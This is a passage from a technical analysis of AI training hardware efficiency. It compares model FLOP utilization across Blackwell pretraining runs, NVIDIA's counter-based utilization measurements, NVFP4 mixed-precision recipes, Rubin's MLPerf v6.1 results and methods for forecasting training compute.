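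**HBM.** Beam keeps its residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, in 32 bits instead of 16, so each addition moves 10 bytes per value instead of 6. Even without kernel fusion, all the residual additions and normalizations in a step would take only about 0.03 seconds at full HBM bandwidth. A 16-bit stream would save about 0.01 seconds of that. Sorting tokens by expert and applying activation functions might take about another 0.06 seconds, bringing the total to about 4% of the step.

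The expert matrix products should also have bandwidth to spare. With tokens pooled across 64 GPUs, each expert would receive about 16,000 tokens and perform about 1,500 FLOP per byte, more than five times the ridge point. Memory capacity didn't obviously limit speed either, because pretraining needed no activation recomputation. An inefficient kernel could still waste bandwidth, but nothing in the published details suggests that HBM was the main reason for the 21% MFU.

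Some of the utilization loss came from collecting training statistics rather than from moving the model's data. Collecting them from 6,000 GPUs initially took about 15 seconds, so Reflection did it only once every 100 steps. A new system cut this to about 1 second, and Reflection then collected them every 10 steps. Averaged over all steps, collection took about 0.15 seconds per step with the old system and 0.10 seconds with the new one, or about 6% and 4% of a 2.4-second step. Both figures are many times the estimated overhead of the 32-bit residual stream.

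Reflection calculates MFU from only the 6,144 GPUs used for training. It excludes the eight in each rack that served as spares and ran lower-priority jobs. Counting all 6,912 installed GPUs would reduce the run's average MFU from 13.9% to 12.3%, though this would ignore the spares' other work.

### Other pretraining runs on Blackwell

Two other developers have disclosed enough to calculate throughput on Blackwell. The next table counts 6 FLOP per active parameter, as Reflection does, and uses the same peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

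| Run | GPUs | Active parameters | Tokens | Delivered TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU (BF16 peak) | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 B200s | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 518 | 23% | Tuned training steps |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 472 | 21% | Steady state |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 287 | 12.8% | All 21.9 days |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 227 | 10.1% | All 33 days |

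Upstage trained Solar Open, a Korean-English MoE model, in a mix of FP8 and BF16. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a final speed of 7,200 tokens per second. This must be per GPU, since 480 GPUs at that speed would finish the 19.7 trillion tokens in 66 days, within the planned three months. The run recomputed all its activations, and the MFU excludes that recomputation.

Upstage's engineers started on H200s at 3,200 tokens per second, and the same training reached only 4,000 when they moved it to B200s. This 25% gain is far below the increase in either peak compute (2.3 times) or memory bandwidth (1.7 times), so neither can have been the main limit at first. Software changes then raised the speed by another 80%:

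- Going from 16 to 60 servers had cut throughput per GPU from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. Splitting the weights within groups of 10 servers, instead of across all 60, brought it back to 5,400.
- The router converted its values to 32 bits for stability and never converted them back, so later matrix products ran in 32 bits too. Fixing this added 13.7%.
- A PyTorch update that brought better compilation and FP8 support added 11.3%.

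The final speed on the GB300s was 2.25 times that on the H200s, almost exactly the ratio of the chips' BF16 peaks, and MFU was 23% on both. The match is probably a coincidence, because the H200 speed was measured before the fixes, several of which would have helped the H200s too.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter MoE model that Arcee trained with the compute provider Prime Intellect. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days. The resulting utilization of 10% includes all interruptions, so the comparable figure for Beam is 12.8%, not 21%. Including attention, which the calculation omits, could raise Arcee's figure to about 12%.

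The Trinity GPUs were in HGX servers, according to NVIDIA, so each NVLink domain had 8 GPUs instead of 72. Arcee kept expert parallelism within a server and chose fewer, larger experts to improve throughput. As with Beam, the hardware was new and unreliable at first. Sirovatka and colleagues report recurring GPU faults that firmware updates gradually reduced. They also report a speedup of about 5% from switching to a newer version of PyTorch partway through the run. In Atkins's judgment, the same training would have taken two to three months on Hopper chips.

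The largest disclosed NVFP4 run trained NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an MoE model with 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. This took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as Beam. NVIDIA's account of the pretraining gives no GPU count, duration or throughput, so the MFU cannot be calculated. NVIDIA does name the GB200 as the hardware for a later phase with sequences of up to a million tokens.

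The account still helps show how much of such a run can use 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts. If 15% of the FLOP ran in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4, a GB200 could reach at most 69% of its NVFP4 peak. Some of the higher-precision layers used MXFP8, according to the model card (NVIDIA, 2026), so the true ceiling depends on details NVIDIA doesn't give.

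NVIDIA also tried to reduce network traffic by combining gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. After about 8 trillion tokens, the training loss began to rise. The engineers traced this to the output layer, where small contributions to the gradient disappeared when the software added them up in BF16. They restarted from an earlier checkpoint with 32-bit gradients, which doubled the gradient traffic but made training stable. With Beam's layout, using 32-bit gradients instead of BF16 would add about 0.3 seconds of network time per step.

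## NVIDIA's own training fleet and its mixed-precision run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs

Published MFU figures depend on a formula for how many FLOP a model requires per token. In 2026, Pedersen and colleagues described a different method, which NVIDIA uses on its own clusters and which reads utilization from counters inside the GPU. Their data cover hundreds of ordinary H100 jobs and a month of pretraining on GB200s. Throughput in the GB200 run hardly changed when the engineers switched off the faster number formats.

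### Utilization from hardware counters

NVIDIA GPUs count the clock cycles in which their Tensor Cores are executing instructions. In a given format, a Tensor Core does a fixed number of FLOP per cycle, so the share of active cycles approximates the FLOP per cycle as a share of the maximum. The rated peak also assumes the maximum clock speed, which a chip near its power or heat limit can't hold. Multiplying by the ratio of the clock speeds corrects for this:

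counter-based utilization = (active Tensor Core cycles ÷ all cycles) × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

Suppose an H100's Tensor Cores are active for 40% of cycles at an average clock speed of 1,500 MHz. If the maximum clock speed is 1,830 MHz, utilization is 0.40 × 1,500 ÷ 1,830 = 33%. This corresponds to 324 TFLOP/s if the work is in BF16 and 649 TFLOP/s if it is in FP8. The percentage is the same for both formats because the counter records Tensor Core activity.

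The method needs no information about the model and no changes to the training code, so NVIDIA can apply it to every job. But it counts all the work the Tensor Cores do, including recomputation, which makes it closer to hardware utilization than to MFU. It also counts padding. A GPU calculates a matrix product in tiles of a fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. If a matrix has 1,100 rows and each tile has 256, the GPU processes five tiles, or 1,280 rows, which is 16% more work than necessary. For large matrices whose dimensions are multiples of 128, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2–3% extra work.

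The method was tested on 500 matrix products of random sizes for each chip and format. In FP16, FP8 and NVFP4, the counters differed from the true utilization by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points on average. The counters exclude work done by the general-purpose cores, which is a tiny share of the FLOP.

A low reading means the Tensor Cores are idle, but it doesn't show why. When a robotics model on 256 H100s had unexpectedly low utilization, engineers found that someone had left a debugging option on. It made the CPUs run a check during every data exchange between GPUs, which kept the Tensor Cores idle. Removing it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5, with no change to the memory or the model.

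### Utilization of 608 jobs on H100s

NVIDIA developed the method after a two-week review of several large internal clusters, where the average training MFU was about 20%. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as healthy. The average is uncertain because only about a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU.

They also compared the counters with reported MFU for 608 jobs that one research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used 8 to 5,888 GPUs. On average, they reached 248 TFLOP/s per GPU, a reported MFU of 25.1% against the BF16 peak. The counters gave almost the same mean, 25.0%. The next table shows the jobs with at least 512 GPUs.

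| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU (BF16 peak) | Delivered TFLOP/s per GPU | Mean difference from counters, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 236 | 3.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 239 | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 167 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 346 | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 123 | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 237 | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 135 | 1.5 |

Utilization doesn't fall steadily with the number of GPUs, probably because the jobs trained different models. The mean of 25.1% gives a job on 8 GPUs the same weight as one on 5,888. Weighting all 608 jobs by GPU count lowers the mean to 23.3%.

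Even the best group in the table delivered less per GPU than Meta's Llama 3 405B run, which reached 380 to 430 TFLOP/s. Research jobs are often short, and their users may have little reason to tune them, so the survey doesn't show what a long production run would achieve. But it does support the suspicion that published figures overstate typical utilization.

### Errors in reported MFU

The largest disagreements were in jobs on 288 GPUs, whose reported MFU averaged 40.1% and differed from the counter readings by an average of 18 percentage points. One of these jobs had a reported MFU of 54.3%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the counters showed 25.6%.

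The job trained an MoE model that shrinks each token from 2,048 values to 512 before sending it to the experts. This cuts each expert's arithmetic to a quarter, but NVIDIA's training software counted FLOPs at the full width, which inflated the total about threefold. With the correct count, the MFU was only 18.5%.

A second error affected models that mix several types of layer, including Mamba layers, which summarize the preceding text in a fixed-size state instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The software counted every layer as attention plus a dense feed-forward layer, so it reported 24.5% MFU when the counters showed 15.6%. After engineers fixed the formula, the software reported about 18% for similar jobs, within one percentage point of the counters.

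These two errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Excluding those jobs raises the correlation between MFU and the counters from 0.53 to 0.78, but the two measures still differ by more than 10 points for about a sixth of the remaining jobs. Pedersen and colleagues say that large differences consistently traced back to wrong FLOP counts, but they identify the cause in only a few cases. Padding and recomputation could explain some of the others.

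In a third case, the gap ran in the opposite direction. The reported MFU for a model that generates images and video was 26% on 256 GB200s, while the counters showed 34%. The formula had left out the forward pass that the GPUs repeat to save memory, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. Google's definition of MFU excludes recomputation, so by that definition the original 26% was right and 33% is the hardware utilization, though the paper treats the change as a correction.

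All of these errors occurred at NVIDIA, which makes both the chips and the training software, so other developers' figures may contain similar ones. Figures for MoE models with unusual layers are the most likely to be affected. An outside reader can catch a large error by dividing the delivered FLOP/s by the tokens per second and comparing the result with six times the number of active parameters.

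NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Super, which also shrinks tokens before they reach the experts and has 12.7 billion active parameters, passes this test. NVIDIA's August 2026 benchmarks list 864 TFLOP/s and 10,240 tokens per second for each GB300, or 84 billion FLOP per token. The simple formula gives 76 billion, and attention, Mamba layers and extra prediction layers can plausibly account for the difference. The documentation for one of NVIDIA's FLOP counters, *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, specifies the smaller width for experts in such models.

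### An effective peak for a mix of formats

The GB200 run trained an MoE model with Mamba and attention layers on 6,144 GPUs, the same number as Reflection's Beam run. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 711 hours of training, or about 30 days, divided into 174 jobs. The run used NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 together, so no single dense peak was the right denominator for MFU. They calculated an effective peak instead:

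effective peak = (total FLOP) ÷ (sum over formats of FLOP in that format ÷ dense peak of that format)

This is a harmonic mean weighted by FLOP, and it gives the same kind of ceiling as the earlier mixed-format examples for Rubin and the GB300. Suppose 60% of the FLOP are in NVFP4, 10% in FP8 and 30% in BF16. On a GB200, the minimum time for the arithmetic is

time per PFLOP = 0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.1 ÷ 5 + 0.3 ÷ 2.5 = 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.20 seconds

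The effective peak is therefore 5 PFLOP/s, half of the NVFP4 peak. An ordinary weighted average would give 7.25 PFLOP/s, which no run with this mix could reach.

### Constant throughput without the faster formats

During several debugging periods, the engineers ran everything in BF16. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because it is measured against peak throughput, which is lower in BF16. In the example above, a GPU that delivers 600 TFLOP/s has an MFU of 12% with mixed formats and 24% in BF16.

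The counters rose along with MFU, and the two agreed to within about one percentage point in both modes, so the change was more than an accounting effect. The Tensor Cores needed more cycles for the same work in BF16 and were active for a larger share of the time, while with the faster formats they finished sooner and then sat idle.

This is evidence that a higher rated peak can add almost nothing to training speed, but it has limits. Pedersen and colleagues don't identify what the Tensor Cores were waiting for. They plot the counter readings and MFU only relative to the run's average MFU, and they describe throughput only as roughly constant, so the absolute speed and the exact size of the change aren't public. The BF16 periods were also for debugging, not a controlled test. Extra checks could have slowed them, in which case the faster formats helped even less than it appears, but the engineers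 may have changed other settings too.

The result is less surprising if utilization was already low. At 600 TFLOP/s, a GPU takes 1.67 seconds per PFLOP. In the example, switching to BF16 raises the minimum Tensor Core time from 0.20 to 0.40 seconds. If nothing else changed and none of the added time overlapped with other work, throughput would fall by 11%. But BF16 training avoids converting values to smaller formats, and some of the longer computation could run while the GPU waits for data from other GPUs. Together these could bring the loss close to zero.

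The run also provides some evidence that loading the inputs of matrix products from HBM was not the main limit. If it had been, BF16 training should have been much slower, because BF16 weights and activations take two to four times as many bytes as the smaller formats. Traffic that stays in 16 or 32 bits could still have limited both modes, as could the network or the CPUs.

The model is similar in design to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA also trained mostly in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that engineers switched copies of that model to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens to check the health of the training. But neither paper says that Nemotron 3 Ultra's training was the run on 6,144 GPUs.

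### NVFP4 and MXFP8 on Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's benchmarks of Nemotron 3 Super compare formats in a more controlled way, because the two runs on each chip use the same 64 GPUs, batch size and layout. The next table adds two earlier releases of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* (releases A and B) to the August 2026 results. Release B includes the B300.

| Release | Chip | MXFP8, TFLOP/s | NVFP4, TFLOP/s | Gain |
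|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | GB300 | 831 | 864 | 4% |
| August 2026 | GB200 | 600 | 610 | 2% |
| Earlier, A | GB300 | 827 | 845 | 2% |
| Earlier, A | GB200 | 598 | 598 | 0% |
| Earlier, B | GB300 | 817 | 839 | 3% |
| Earlier, B | GB200 | 571 | 587 | 3% |
| Earlier, B | B300 | 667 | 689 | 3% |

Gains this small are partly explained by how little of the training time the Tensor Cores need at peak speed. At 831 TFLOP/s, a GB300 takes 1.20 seconds per PFLOP, but its Tensor Cores could do that work in 0.20 seconds at the FP8 peak or 0.07 seconds at the NVFP4 peak. Moving every FLOP from FP8 to NVFP4 would therefore save 0.13 seconds and raise throughput by only 12%. The same calculation gives 6% for the GB200.

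In practice, much of the model stays in higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model, gives the format of each part:

- **NVFP4:** most linear layers, including the experts, in the first 85% of the network
- **MXFP8:** the output projections of the Mamba layers
- **BF16:** the last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the layers that shrink and restore tokens around the experts, the extra prediction layers and the embeddings

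The model's dimensions suggest that roughly 60% of its FLOP run in NVFP4. If the benchmarks use this recipe, NVFP4 could add at most about 7% on the GB300 and 4% on the GB200 at rated speeds. The gains measured in August were about half that, probably because of format conversion and the experts' small matrix products. On Llama 3.1 405B, where matrix products take up much more of the step, NVFP4 added over a third.

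NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 but lists its throughput only in MXFP8, at 923 TFLOP/s on the GB200 and 1,281 on the GB300. A public comparison of the two formats on this larger model would show whether the gain grows with model size.

### Why some layers stay in BF16

An NVFP4 value has a sign and one of only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The software scales each block of 16 values so that the largest becomes 6, then rounds the others. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA keeps the rounding errors from spoiling the training:

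- About 15% of the linear layers stay in higher precision, most of them at the end of the network. Attention, the embeddings and the output layer also stay in BF16 or 32 bits.
- Before calculating weight gradients, the software mixes groups of 16 values using a matrix of positive and negative ones, which spreads out extreme values. It transforms both inputs, so the effect cancels in the product.
- Each 16 × 16 block of weights shares a scale factor, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
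- Gradients round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero.

Training diverged when NVIDIA put every linear layer in NVFP4, and the last few layers caused the problem. With the full recipe, a 12-billion-parameter model trained stably on 10 trillion tokens. Its validation loss, which measures prediction error on text outside the training data, stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate fell. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. On coding tests, the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%.

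This experiment is evidence about accuracy, not speed. The later white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding values and then multiplying them in BF16. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra with real 4-bit multiplication.

Newer work has reduced the loss of accuracy but still needs the BF16 layers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined several improvements to the recipe, including an unbiased way to round gradients that adds less noise. After 1 trillion tokens, the training loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81% above it for a small MoE model. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens. They warn against relying on short tests, because the ranking of the recipes didn't settle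 until well past 150 billion tokens.

The gap seems to shrink in larger models. Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss averaged less than 0.4% above that of copies that started from NVFP4 checkpoints and continued in BF16. Those copies ran for only 74 billion tokens, so they are an imperfect stand-in for a model trained in BF16 throughout.

A small increase in loss can outweigh a small gain in speed. NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, a simpler 4-bit format, on an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and the MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If the same relationship held between NVFP4 and BF16, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more tokens. That would outweigh a throughput gain of 2–4%, though not the larger gain on Llama.

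This extrapolation from one small model is rough, and it may overstate the penalty, because a slightly higher loss doesn't always lower test scores. When NVIDIA switched a copy of Nemotron 3 Super from NVFP4 to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but the test scores didn't. Developers can also remove most of the extra loss by finishing training in higher precision. For the 12-billion-parameter model, using BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap in loss with FP8. Using BF16 only in the forward pass over that period, which put about 6% of the total computation in BF16, reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

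## Vera Rubin in the MLPerf Training tests of November 2026

The first public training results for Rubin came on 16 November 2026, in round v6.1 of the MLPerf Training benchmarks. On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 for the same number of GB300s. In the other six tests, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. These gains are all smaller than the increases in HBM bandwidth (2.4 times) and in peak compute in FP8 (3.5 times) and NVFP4 (2.3 times).

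### What a training time measures

An MLPerf result is the wall-clock time a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the benchmarks as full-system tests of models, software and hardware, so a good time may be due as much to the network or the code as to the chip. Vendors run the tests on their own clusters and supply explanations of the results. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects these explanations and notes that they don't reflect MLCommons' views.

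A ratio of times equals a ratio of delivered FLOP/s only if both systems do the same amount of training. A larger batch or a less precise number format can require more tokens to reach the target. The times also include evaluating the model. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each result averages several runs but can still vary by roughly 5% either way. If two results vary independently by that much, their ratio is uncertain by about 7%, so the DeepSeek-V3 ratio, which is 1.94 before rounding, could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.1.

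### Results of the v6.1 round

NVIDIA (2026) published the following comparisons of Rubin and GB300 systems with the same number of GPUs, along with the entry number of each result in MLCommons' database.

| Test | Type of training | GPUs | Rubin speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | MoE language model | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | MoE language model | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6 |
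| Llama 2 70B | LoRA fine-tuning of a dense model | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning on an MoE model | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommender system | 128 | 1.4 |

In the Qwen test, the model writes answers, the system scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. NVIDIA's fastest time was 10.44 minutes, with 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Rubin systems set the fastest times on every test except DeepSeek-V3, where a cluster of 10,240 GB300s was faster because it had ten times as many GPUs.

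The estimate of Rubin's MFU relative to the GB300's depends on the number format, because the ratio of their rated peak compute differs between formats. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s in MXFP8 in the June round. If both chips used MXFP8 in November, Rubin had 3.5 times the peak compute but trained 1.94 times as fast, so its MFU was about 55% of the GB300's. If both used NVFP4, the figure would be 83%.

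The seven tests no longer include Llama 3.1 405B, which had the largest matrix products of any model in the June round. Llama 3.1 8B is the only dense language model left in pretraining. Its test starts from random weights and covers only an early part of training, according to AMD, which led the test's design. The round therefore does not directly measure how much faster Rubin trains a large dense model, the kind that gained most from lower precision on Blackwell.

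### The GB300 baseline for DeepSeek-V3

The twofold gain on DeepSeek-V3 partly reflects how well each system scaled to 1,024 GPUs. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a time of 16 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs. The next table compares the Rubin results with GB300 results from both rounds, including the June time on 256 GPUs from charts Wccftech reproduced.

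| Chip and round | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, November 2026 | 256 | about 16 | about 68 |
| Rubin, November 2026 | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 256 | 27.6 | 118 |
| GB300, November 2026 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

On 256 GPUs, Rubin was only 1.7 times as fast as the GB300, even though the GB300 result was five months older. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs raised the total GPU time by about 3% on Rubin and 16% on the GB300.

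The GB300 can scale better than that. In NVIDIA's own DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, throughput per GPU was still 98.5% of its original level after the same increase in GPUs. The 1,024-GPU entry may have used a batch that needed more tokens, or been tuned less carefully, although NVIDIA calls its GB300 baseline highly optimized. The gain from the chip itself on this model is probably between 1.7 and 1.9, which is closer to the gains in the other tests than the headline figure is.

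### Why the gains are smaller than the ratings

Rubin would have trained at least 2.3 times as fast as the GB300 if HBM bandwidth or FP8 or NVFP4 arithmetic had limited every part of the GB300's step, and if Rubin had used its resources equally well. The measured speedups were smaller, so some of the time must have gone to work that sped up less, or Rubin's software must have used the chip less efficiently. BF16 arithmetic and NVLink communication are obvious candidates for that work, because their ratings rose by factors of only 1.6 and 1.67. Even those factors are too large to explain the two tests in which Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast.

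**BF16 arithmetic** could account for much of the shortfall on Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA's example of NVFP4 training for this model keeps attention, the output layer and the last four of its 32 layers in BF16. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, these parts make up about 29% of the FLOP. The minimum time for the arithmetic would be

GB300: 0.29 ÷ 2.5 + 0.71 ÷ 15 = 0.163 seconds per PFLOP

Rubin: 0.29 ÷ 4 + 0.71 ÷ 35 = 0.093 seconds per PFLOP

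At these speeds, Rubin would be about 1.8 times as fast, not far above the measured 1.6. The explanation fits DeepSeek-V3 less well if most of that run used MXFP8, the format in which Rubin's peak rose the most.

**Small batches** make communication a larger part of each step. If every GPU trained Llama 3.1 8B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens per step, using the same formats, the arithmetic would take at least 69 milliseconds on a GB300 and 39 on Rubin. Combining the gradients and collecting the updated weights would move about 32 GB per GPU in BF16, which takes 36 milliseconds over the GB300's NVLink and 21 over Rubin's. Good software overlaps much of this communication with computation. Production runs can also use larger batches because they usually have far more tokens to process.

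Kernel launch delays also matter more with small models and batches, and a faster GPU doesn't shorten them. They might help explain the 1.4-fold gains, but no published profile of these runs shows where the time went.

**Communication between racks** can't explain the low gains in most of the tests. Five of the seven used no more than 72 GPUs, which fit in a single rack, and none of the five gained more than 1.6 times. The DeepSeek-V3 run needed at least 15 racks and gained the most. NVIDIA attributes Rubin's good scaling on that test to its sixth-generation NVLink and its ConnectX-9 network adapters. (A summary on NVIDIA's page gives the NVLink speed as 3.6 TB/s per GPU, the figure from before the October cut to 3 TB/s.)

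Fixed overheads seem too small to change the ratio much. A fixed delay of about 10 seconds would explain the whole 3% loss on DeepSeek-V3 between 256 and 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Subtracting that delay from both chips' times on 1,024 GPUs raises the ratio only from 1.94 to 1.98.

The other tests used fewer GPUs, so most of them took longer. In June, NVIDIA trained FLUX.1 in 17.1 minutes on 512 GB300s. The same training would take up to two hours on 72, so a few seconds of startup time can't explain Rubin's speedup of only 1.5 times on that test. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, the shortest of the language tests, took 0.4 minutes on 512 GB300s and would take at most 2.8 minutes on 72. Removing 10 seconds from both the GB300 and Rubin times would raise the speedup on that test only from 1.5 to about 1.55.

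**New software** is a more likely cause. In *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October, less than seven weeks before the results, that the racks had become available in CoreWeave's cloud. The vLLM team (2026), which develops a widely used open-source program for running language models, says that kernels written for Blackwell run on Rubin. Versions tuned for Rubin have since followed for attention, matrix products and MoE layers.

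To get the most out of Rubin's higher HBM bandwidth, vLLM can divide an expert's weights so that each streaming multiprocessor reads only from the nearest part of the memory. A port from Blackwell can miss this kind of change. vLLM's work is on inference, but training code that ignores the location of data may also fall short of the rated bandwidth.

In its post, NVIDIA describes Rubin's software as already highly mature, but also reports that newer software sped up Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and DLRMv4 in reruns that MLCommons hasn't verified. At least these three submissions were therefore slower than the hardware allowed.

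**Power** may have limited the arithmetic as well. NVIDIA credited part of the GB300's lead over the GB200 to a higher power limit, and Rubin needs much more power than the GB300 unless each operation takes much less energy. Koparkar reports that in a separate inference test, a system with 32 Rubin GPUs drew 100.9 kW and one with 48 GB300s drew 60 kW, or 3.2 and 1.25 kW per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment. The Rubin system was serving 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 system 48, so the comparison doesn't show how much power either chip draws in training. It does suggest that Rubin can draw considerably more power, but it doesn't show whether that is enough to sustain its FP8 peak.

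Both chips have the same memory capacity, so Rubin could not gain from a layout that needs more memory. This probably made little difference on DeepSeek-V3, which NVIDIA already trained on GB300s without recomputing activations.

Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's HBM bandwidth but ran the Qwen reinforcement learning test only 1.4 times as fast. Generating answers is usually limited by HBM bandwidth, so reinforcement learning should benefit from Rubin more than ordinary training does. If the bandwidth-limited work had sped up by the full 2.4 times and nothing else had changed, that work would have taken about half of the GB300's time. The training part should also have sped up, so either the bandwidth-limited share was smaller or Rubin didn't use all its bandwidth. Some GPUs could also have been idle while the longest answers finished.

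### Early results as a guide to later ones

Koparkar calls the Rubin figures "early results" and expects software to improve them. Blackwell's record supports this in general but gives a very wide range for the size of the gain:

| Training software and model | Chip | Gain on the same chip | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Bridge, Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 | GB200 | 4% | 7 months |
| Megatron Bridge, Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 | GB300 | 5% | 7 months |
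| MLPerf, Llama 3.1 405B, including the move to NVFP4 | GB200 | 42% | 5 months |
| Megatron Core, DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 50% | 6 months |
| TorchTitan, DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | about 6 times | Not stated |
| JAX, DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | nearly 10 times | 6 months |

The last two gains are weak evidence of the chip's potential, because both frameworks started far behind NVIDIA's own library. Engineers had done less to tune TorchTitan, the PyTorch project's training software, for these systems. NVIDIA's MLPerf entries start from well-tuned code, so the first four rows are a better guide to Rubin.

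Headline times can also exaggerate the improvement. NVIDIA's best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by a factor of 2.7 between the June and November 2025 rounds, but the gain per GPU was only 42%. NVIDIA credited more GPUs, better software and NVFP4. CoreWeave credits software, not extra GPUs, for its improvement on the same model since June 2025. But its June 2026 result, 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GPUs, used GB300s, which weren't in the June 2025 round.

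Rubin might repeat the GB300's 50% gain on DeepSeek-V3. If it did, and the GB300 didn't improve further, Rubin's lead on 1,024 GPUs would grow from 1.94 to 2.9 times, still below the 3.5-fold increase in FP8 compute. However, Rubin can already run kernels written for Blackwell, so its first results probably include many of the improvements that reached the GB300 later. New code may also speed up the GB300. Wider use of NVFP4 or better placement of data in memory could still bring gains that have no close precedent on Blackwell.

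### Published training on Rubin so far

No developer appears to have published an MFU for Rubin or the results of a production-scale pretraining run on it. Most other performance figures for the chip concern inference. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's early Rubin systems generated ten times as many tokens per watt as GB200s when running DeepSeek-R1. Such gains can't be used to estimate training performance, because generating text depends much more on memory bandwidth than training does.

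A rough estimate of Rubin's MFU on DeepSeek-V3 is 16% to 18% of the FP8 peak. A GB300 delivered 1,640 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's June 2026 benchmark, and multiplying this by Rubin's gain of 1.7 to 1.94 gives about 2,800 to 3,200 TFLOP/s per GPU. The estimate assumes that the GB300s trained at about the same speed in MLPerf as in the benchmark, and that time to quality is a fair measure of throughput.

The 1,024-GPU DeepSeek-V3 run lasted about four minutes and used 71 GPU-hours, while Reflection's Beam pretraining used about 3.2 million GPU-hours on GB300s. The DeepSeek-V3 run was too short to show how often Rubin racks fail, how quickly jobs recover or whether the chips hold their clock speeds for weeks.

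## Estimating the training compute that future chips will deliver

Forecasts of AI training often start from a number of chips, because chip production and power supply are easier to project than the speed of a run that nobody has started. The conversion to training compute is a single product:

training FLOP = GPUs × seconds × dense peak per GPU × MFU

If the time includes stoppages, the product must also include goodput. The peak and the MFU must be for the same number format. A forecaster who multiplies a new chip's peak by the MFU of runs on an older chip assumes that utilization will be the same on the new chip, and often in a new format as well.

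### Utilization in Epoch AI's estimates

A research group that tracks trends in AI made one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind in 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* extrapolates growth in training compute of about four times a year to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. To find how many chips this would take, it uses the H100's FP8 peak, 40% utilization and six months of training:

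16 million GPUs × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds = 2 × 10^29 FLOP

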